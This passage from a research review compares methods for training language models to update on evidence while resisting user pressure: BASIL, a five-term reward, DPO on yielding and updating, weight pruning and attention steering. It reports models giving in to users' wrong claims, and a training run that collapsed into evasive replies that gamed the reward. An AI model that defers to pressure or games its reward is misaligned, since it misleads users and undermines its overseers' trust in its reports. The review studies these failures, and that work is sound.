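Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid the need for known probabilities by asking the model for its own. For a claim X and a piece of evidence E, the model estimates the probability of X, the probability of E if X is true, and the probability of E if X is false. A program then computes the posterior that these estimates imply:

P\*(X given E) = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

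Suppose the model gives the claim a 40% probability and the evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The consistent posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. If the model states 85% when asked directly, it has updated more than its own estimates justify. The method does not require known correct answers, so Atwell and colleagues could apply it to moral judgements and cultural norms as well as to predictions of how conversations end.

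They asked each model for its posterior in three versions: the evidence alone, the evidence plus a named third person who believes the claim, and the evidence plus a user who believes it. They then trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. In BayesSFT, the model learned to imitate 600 of its most consistent posteriors in all three versions. In BayesDPO, it learned to prefer whichever of two posteriors was more consistent. The table shows how far other people's opinions moved the model, in log odds. A shift of 1.16 would raise a probability from 50% to 76%.

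| Training | Third person's opinion | User's opinion compared with the third person's | User's opinion compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Both methods made the model less responsive to the user in particular and brought its posteriors closer to the consistent ones, but they also made it more responsive to the third person, which the training should have discouraged. When the researchers asked for each probability five times instead of once, the total effect of a user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after BayesSFT but fell to 0.34 after BayesDPO. The evidence for BayesDPO is therefore stronger, although it comes from a single very small model.

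The target is the same in all three versions, so the labels also give every opinion no weight. This is a mistake whenever the person who holds the opinion is right more often than wrong, though a much smaller mistake than deferring completely.

Consistency is a weaker standard than evidential weight. Suppose a model gives "the platypus lays eggs" a probability of 10% but thinks the argument from the letter P is nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The consistent posterior is 50%, so the training would reward the model for moving that far because of an irrelevant argument. Atwell and colleagues also tried correcting the model's starting probabilities with an answer key and rescaling its posteriors to match, which reduced its inconsistency. This doesn't fix the letter P example, because the model's error there is in how strong it thinks the evidence is, not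 in its starting probability.

Pressure from users sometimes made the models more consistent. When a model responded too little to the evidence, the user's opinion happened to push it closer to the right posterior. A developer who looked only at the final probability would count this as better reasoning, even though the model reached a better belief for a bad reason.

### What can spoil the labels

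Even if a dataset balances validity against believability, a judge can undo that balance when it labels the data if believable conclusions sway its judgments of validity (a content effect). Suppose a developer collects 1,000 balanced syllogisms and has Qwen2.5-7B label them, with the error rates that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured. Suppose also that one student model judges validity perfectly, while another accepts an argument whenever it believes the conclusion.

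| Source of the labels | Reward for judging validity | Reward for going by belief |
|---|---|---|
| A prover that makes no mistakes | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning step by step | 89.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answering in one word | 75.8% | 70.8% |

With one-word labels, the two models earn nearly the same reward, so the balancing has achieved little. Human judges also bring beliefs to an argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave judges either a true or a false general view of an unfamiliar subject, such as mirror life, before they judged a specific claim about it. The false view made them more likely to endorse a related false claim. Debate led the human judges to correct themselves but didn't do so for weaker AI models, so a developer who uses a weak model as the judge can't expect debate to fix the model's labels.

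One remedy is to compare two arguments for the same conclusion, so that the judge's opinion of the conclusion can't favour either. *ArgBench*, the collection of argument tasks by Ajjour and colleagues, includes a similar task, in which a model sees an argument and two explanations of why its conclusion follows, and has to pick the valid one. Other datasets ask people which of two arguments for a claim is better. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) criticizes several of these because their arguments are only a sentence or two long and therefore shallow.

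A model can also guess labels from length and wording. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, the synthetic fallacious arguments average 296 words, 36 fewer than the other synthetic arguments. Lengths vary so much that word count alone would distinguish the two kinds only about 54% of the time, assuming equal numbers of each and normally distributed lengths. Writing style could be a more serious cue. GPT-5.2 wrote the fallacious arguments, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 wrote the others, so a model might learn to recognize the writer instead of the fallacy. Using the same writer and instructions for both kinds would remove that cue. Shaikh and colleagues dealt with wording by training on several phrasings of each sentence.

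A model's prior knowledge is the other source of shortcuts. Chen and colleagues test for this by asking questions without their premises. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions that people wrote using Wikipedia pages, models answered 40.0% correctly, when guessing would give 33.3%. On LogiQA 2.0, which comes from the Chinese civil service exam, they answered 52.1% correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A model could therefore get much of the reward on LogiQA 2.0 without following any argument.

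The same test would work on users' objections. The developer could train one model to predict the labels from the conclusions alone and another to predict them from the arguments' length and style. If the set is balanced, neither model should beat chance. If the conclusion-only model does, the developer can replace familiar subjects with invented ones or add contexts that support the opposite answer.

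### The missing dataset

A developer who wanted to train models on users' objections would need examples of all four combinations of good or bad arguments with true or false conclusions. Researchers have produced examples of some of these combinations.

| Data | Good, true | Good, false | Bad, true | Bad, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Reference notes | None | None | Pressure without reasons |
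| Yang and colleagues | None | None | Fabricated support | Fabricated support |
| LoFa | None | None | None | Fallacies |
| SemEval-2026 Task 11 | Valid syllogisms | Valid syllogisms | Invalid syllogisms | Invalid syllogisms |

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing both true and false conclusions with realistic objections. If a model's first answer was right, they had a language model write convincing support for a wrong one, citing an invented paper, author and journal. If the first answer was wrong, they asked for equally fabricated support for the right one. The style is similar in both cases, so it reveals little about whether the conclusion is true, but every argument is bad. The syllogisms cover all four combinations of good or bad argument and true or false conclusion, but only in terms of validity, and they contain no user objections. A brief search found no dataset that crosses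 the quality of arguments with the truth of their conclusions for open-ended objections from users.

Good arguments for false conclusions are the hardest to collect, because the premises have to be true but misleading. A language model told to argue for a wrong answer may invent its premises. Exceptions to general rules are a better source. Most birds can fly and kiwis are birds, so a user who knows only this has a good reason to think kiwis can fly. A large model already knows that kiwis can't fly, so the developer would have to use exceptions the model hasn't learned, or invent a group of animals and state how many of them have the trait. The second option also fixes the likelihood ratio. If 90 of the 100 species in an invented group can fly and one is chosen at random, a model that knows nothing else should be 90% sure it can fly, and should earn the full reward for saying so even when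 the species turns out to be one of the other ten.

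## Whether training can add responsiveness to evidence without adding deference to pressure

If a model accepts good reasons and gives in to insistent users through the same internal process, balanced training data won't help much, because training that weakens one response will also weaken the other. Researchers disagree about how much the two responses share a process. Two groups report making models more resistant to pressure and more responsive to evidence at the same time. Two other groups found that interventions against sycophancy often also reduce useful updating, and they traced the link to components inside the models.

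### A reward with five terms

A reward model that gives each reply one overall score may rate a sycophantic reply about as highly as an accurate one, in which case training on that score does little to discourage sycophancy. To address this, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into terms that target different failures, chiefly changing an answer under pressure and ignoring the evidence supplied.

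The dataset contains 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, opinion and political science. For each question, a language model wrote two opposite positions and a passage of evidence for each. One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The passage in favour cites a Finnish pilot in which recipients kept working as much as a control group, and the passage against cites a study in which such schemes reduced labour supply by 10 to 15%. The user always supports the first position, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. Pairing each speaker with each passage gives six prompts per question. The evidence supports the user's position in three of them and opposes it in the other three.

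The model also gives a reference answer when shown each passage without a user opinion. Mohsin and colleagues kept a group only if its two reference answers contradicted each other, which they checked with a small classifier that estimates the probability that one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The same classifier computes the reward.

| Term | How it scores a reply | What it blocks |
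|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − probability that the reply contradicts the reference answer | Changing position because of the user's claim |
| Context fidelity | Probability that the reference answer entails the reply | Ignoring the passage |
| Position consistency (only when the passage opposes the user) | Probability that the reference answer entails the reply − probability that it contradicts it | Neutral replies that take no position |
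| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | 1 if the reply hedges, plus the probability that the user's opinion entails it | Vague or automatic agreement |
| Factual correctness (mathematics and physics only) | Same formula as context fidelity | Drifting from a checkable answer |

The total is a weighted sum of these terms. A model can't get much of it by refusing to change its answer, because the reference answer changes with the passage.

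No term in the reward uses an answer key, not even the one for factual correctness. When two passages support opposite positions in mathematics, at least one must support a false answer, and the reward still favours following it. In this respect the reward is closer to evidential weight than to correctness. But it gives the user's opinion no weight, even if the user really is an economist. The agreement penalty also applies when the passage supports the user, so a model that rightly agrees loses part of its reward. The other terms favour agreement in that case, so the net effect depends on how the terms are weighted.

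### The warm-up and the results

The model first learned to imitate the reference answers in a supervised fine-tuning warm-up, then went through reinforcement learning with the five-part reward. For each prompt it wrote four replies, and training favoured those that scored above the average, so the model learned nothing when all four scored alike. In an early run, the model drifted towards short, evasive replies that earned similar scores, and training collapsed. Mohsin and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward to replies under 60 words and penalizing the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point.

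The paper reports that the warm-up alone modestly improved resistance to pressure, but its tables show the opposite. When a supposed Nobel laureate pressed an opinion on Llama-3.1-8B, the model's replies stayed consistent with the reference answer 88.7% of the time before training, 74.1% after the warm-up and 95.2% after reinforcement learning. But skipping the warm-up gave a worse final model, so it seems to have been a useful starting point even though it lowered resistance by itself.

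Across seven open models, the share of replies consistent with the reference answer rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. These gains are small because the models already rarely gave way. The most relevant cases are those where the passage opposed the user, since the model had to resist the user and follow the passage. On opinion questions of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency rose from 89.7% to 95.8%. Neutral replies can count as consistent, so the figures may overstate how often the model followed the evidence.

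The other measures of responsiveness to evidence are hard to interpret. The main text treats a higher "context faithfulness" score as better, but an appendix describes a higher score as worse. In that appendix's check with artificial replies, a perfectly resistant model scored 0.001 and a fully sycophantic one 0.748. Another measure has a value of −0.78 after the warm-up, which is impossible if it is an average of probabilities, as the main text defines it.

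Mohsin and colleagues also removed one term at a time. Without the pressure-resistance term, Llama-3.1-8B's replies drifted about five times as much under pressure, while its other scores barely changed. Without the agreement penalty, only hedging and agreement rose sharply. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the terms control independent behaviours, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because each measure nearly duplicates one of the terms and relies on the same classifier.

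The gains carried over to SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark that looked different from the training. In it, a user hints at a wrong answer before the model responds. Training cut the rate of sycophantic answers by about 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. There was no matching test with hints at right answers, so the models may have become less willing to accept those too.

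Some kinds of sycophancy did not improve. When users described the effort they had put into an opinion, the trained model drifted slightly more than the original. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, the trained models offered less undue validation but were no better at questioning users' framing of a problem or resisting their moral views. Mohsin and colleagues explain that these require a model to challenge a premise, whereas the training taught it to resist claims of authority. A model also has to challenge a premise in argument (2), which assumes that all mammals bear live young.

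### Training on one behaviour and on both

Ma and colleagues measured a yielding rate, the share of right answers a model abandons under pressure, and an updating rate, the share of wrong answers it corrects after reading a note. Their questions came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (little-known people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (maths word problems). They used DPO to train three versions of each of their four models: one on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure, one on examples of correcting a wrong answer after reading a note, and one on both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

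| Questions | Pressure only: yielding | Pressure only: updating | Evidence only: yielding | Evidence only: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

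Training on pressure alone did the most harm on EX-FEVER. Training on evidence alone tended to have the opposite fault of making models yield more to pressure. On AQuA, it raised updating by 15.0 points and yielding by 11.7 points.

On EX-FEVER, training on both cut yielding by 26.4 points, most of the reduction achieved by training on pressure alone, without reducing updating. It improved both behaviours on every dataset except AQuA. The loss of 53.7 points therefore came from training on one side only, since the same model avoided it on the same questions when trained on both.

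Ma and colleagues are less optimistic, because joint training still produced a trade-off in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset across the four models. They counted a trade-off whenever one rate improved and another got worse, however slightly. Gemma-3-4B's only trade-off was on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 15.4 points and updating rose by 4.9 points when the user presented the note, but updating fell by 0.5 points, or about two questions, when the note came as a reference.

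Three of the seven trade-offs came from Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training and so had little room to improve. Training on pressure alone was meant to make it yield less often but made it yield more often on all four datasets, which is a failure of the training rather than a trade-off between two skills.

### Shared components

To find out why responsiveness to evidence and deference to pressure often change together, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that produce them. They estimated how much each neuron's response to the user's message pushed the model towards the right or wrong answer. They did the same for attention heads, which move information between words, then compared the most influential parts under pressure with those under evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both behaviours, depending on the model. Two random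 sets of 50 would share almost none.

They also averaged the change in each model's activations after pressure and, separately, after evidence. The two average changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and datasets.

This overlap may have a less interesting cause. Both averages measure the change from a conversation that stops after the question to one with a further message, so anything a model does on receiving any message would appear in both and make them look alike. The overlapping neurons may likewise serve to produce an answer, whatever prompted the change. The results show that the two behaviours share machinery, but not that the shared part determines whether a model gives way.

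Ma and colleagues then tried to separate the two directions by removing from each the part it shares with the other. They added the resulting directions to the models' activations during TruthfulQA questions and counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and updating improved for both kinds of note. Separating the directions raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, but the improvements were small. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points, while updating rose by 4.5 points for reference notes and 1.5 for notes from the user. On a test set of 120 questions, the gains in updating amount to about three questions and one question, respectively.

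### Frontier models and credible sources

Shapira and colleagues found the same link in much larger models. They regard sycophancy as ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and added a sentence to each prompt endorsing one of the answers. They attributed the endorsement to the user or to a source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The sentence endorsed a wrong answer in the half of the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the right answer in the half it had first got wrong.

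| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion | Odds for the source divided by odds for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 14 |

Opus 5 was far better than Sonnet 5 at resisting users, but it was almost as unmoved by textbooks and professors, and so missed corrections it should have accepted. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows that Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between users and credible sources. Neither model is clearly better at updating, because Opus 5 may have held back because it was surer of its answers, and Sonnet 5 also adopted nearly every wrong answer that a credible source endorsed.

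Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in confidence could explain the pattern across models, so they also varied the instructions given to each model. They wrote system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and didn't mention other sources. These prompts reduced deference to the user, but they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two small open models. They also tested the small models with a method that adjusts internal activity.

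Another experiment tested whether models agree in order to please the user. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its answer, and others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by similar amounts in both cases, which suggests that the models weren't agreeing to please the user. However, both versions told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score, which may have suppressed any tendency to do so.

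### Removing a thousand weights

Correlation doesn't show that two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues therefore removed the parts that support sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and checked what else changed. They collected 512 cases in which each model gave way to a user's unsupported claim. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic replies would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ measures how improbable the reply is under the model. They left alone the weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest estimates to zero.

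Removing the chosen weights made Llama-3.1-8B give way less often. When the user pushed back after its answer, for example, it gave way in 48.6% of cases instead of 84.7%. Its scores on general tests hardly changed. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models also became less responsive to credible sources, although none of the examples used to choose the weights included one. The table shows, in log odds, how far a claim moved each model towards the answer given in the claim.

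| Who named the answer | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, the pull towards right answers fell by about half and the pull towards wrong ones by 35 to 40%, so the removal harmed Llama's judgement more than it helped. In Qwen, the pull towards wrong answers fell further. The two pulls are coupled in both models, but the harm this causes differs.

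Shapira and colleagues also chose weights again using only cases in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore overlap only partly, which gives training some room to separate them. Shapira and colleagues expect that this will take targeted training, which they didn't try.

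### Steering attention between the user and the evidence

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, separated the two behaviours without any training. Their benchmark, CoPE-Bench, has 300 test questions and puts each to a model in six versions:

- the question alone
- with a user who endorses the right answer
- with a user who endorses a wrong answer
- with a passage that supports the right answer
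- with a passage that supports a different wrong answer
- with the misleading user and the misleading passage together

In the last version, the model's reply shows whether it kept its own answer, followed the user or followed the passage. He and colleagues scored only questions that the model answered correctly without help.

The method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model quotes the parts of the prompt that express user pressure and those that give relevant information. In the second, it answers the original prompt while the method reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. Attention gives each earlier word a share that determines how much it influences the next word. If the words expressing pressure have a share s and the method multiplies their weight by α, their new share is αs / (1 − (1 − α)s). With α at 0.3, a share of 20% falls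 to about 7%.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The first column covers all prompts with a misleading user and the second all prompts with a misleading passage.

| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Adopted the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Rewriting the prompt to filter out opinion | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Decoding that favours the supplied text | 42.6% | 53.8% |
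| Boosting attention to relevant text (AutoPASTA) | 30.8% | 58.2% |
| Steering attention both ways | 6.0% | 60.2% |
| Steering attention both ways, but on random words | 30.2% | 42.0% |

The three rival methods each improved one behaviour but worsened the other. Steering in both directions improved both behaviours, and the results with random words show that the choice of words mattered. This method also gave the best balance on the other four models, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters.

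In a second version of the test, the claim and the passage arrived after the model had answered. When the two conflicted, Qwen3.5-9B adopted the passage's answer 30.1% of the time. A system prompt explaining the difference between information and unsupported claims raised this to 52.6%, and attention steering raised it to 75.1%. The prompt alone helped all five models, so they could already make part of the distinction when told to.

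He and colleagues define success in a way that suits their question but not every training target. They count a model as stubborn if it keeps the true answer when given a false passage. For TruthfulQA questions, that passage is only a short note stating a wrong option. A reward for soundness would favour rejecting the note, and a reward for evidential weight would favour following it only if it deserved more trust than the model's memory.

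### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether an intervention acts only on deference to pressure or also on updating in response to evidence. Training on pressure alone, prompts that warn only about the user, and pruning chosen only from cases of sycophancy all reduced updating too. The five-part reward, attention steering and most of the joint training by Ma and colleagues targeted both behaviours and usually did better. Persuasion-Balanced Training, which also rewarded both, increased resistance while keeping acceptance of corrections steady. The two behaviours seem to be entangled in models by default, but this is a poor guide to what a reward that covers both can achieve. The main exceptions are the AQuA results and Qwen3-8B, which Ma and colleagues call the hardest case because it seldom yielded and often updated even before training.

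The effect of model size is harder to assess because no experiment here applied the same two-sided training to a small model and a large one. Mohsin et al. and Ma et al. trained only models with roughly three to nine billion parameters, and the results for frontier models come from prompting alone. Larger models may be easier to train, since they can better tell good evidence from bad, or harder if, like Qwen3-8B, they start with few failures to learn from.

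The position of the evidence also matters. Mohsin and colleagues provide it with the question during training, before the model has answered. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the model has already answered and must admit a mistake. He and colleagues tested both arrangements. Without steering, three of their five models were clearly less likely to follow the passage over the user when the passage came second.

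A separate passage also makes the task easier because a model can learn to trust passages and ignore opinions without judging either. In conversation, the user usually supplies the reason and the pressure in the same sentence, as in "It's a monotreme, and those lay eggs, as any biologist will tell you." Attention steering assigns each word to one category or the other, which may be difficult in such a sentence. The best sign that training can go beyond this shortcut comes from Ma and colleagues. After joint training, Llama-3.1-8B made more corrections on three of the four datasets even when the user presented the note as an opinion. But the notes were still paragraphs of facts and the pressure was still a bare challenge, so the model could have told them apart by appearance.

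The studies also define a good update differently. The notes from Ma and colleagues always support the right answer, so a correctness reward would favour every update the researchers count as rational. The conflicting passages in CoPE-Bench always support a wrong answer, so the same reward would favour no update towards them. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other while weighing evidence the same way in both.

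### What the studies can say about validity, soundness and evidential weight

All four studies compare pressure alone, or a named source, with supplied evidence. None compares a valid argument with an invalid one, or varies only whether an argument's premises are true, so they bear on the three targets only indirectly. A model that passed every test could still be persuaded by a fluent fallacy or an invented citation, since both look like evidence.

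One condition in the work by Shapira and colleagues comes close to testing this. Some users claimed to have a reason, with sentences such as "The relevant principle points to" a certain option, but named no principle. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to these users 89.7% of the time, and to users who simply pushed back 84.7% of the time. A system prompt that encouraged reflection cut the rate to 25.1% for users who simply pushed back, but only to 79.2% for those who claimed to have a reason.

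Their experiments also come closest to measuring evidential weight, because some prompts stated how often a source had been right, which lets a developer calculate the correct update. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer 90%, a rival 5% and the other eight options 5% between them. A source then names the rival. If a mistaken source is equally likely to pick any wrong option, the rival's probability should rise to about 11% if the source is right 20% of the time, 32% if it is right half the time, and 81% if it is right 90% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed sources more often as the stated accuracy rose, but didn't check whether the change was the right size. Labels calculated this way would teach a model how much to trust a speaker, but a user's argument has no stated accuracy, and its weight depends on what the premises are and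 whether they support the conclusion.
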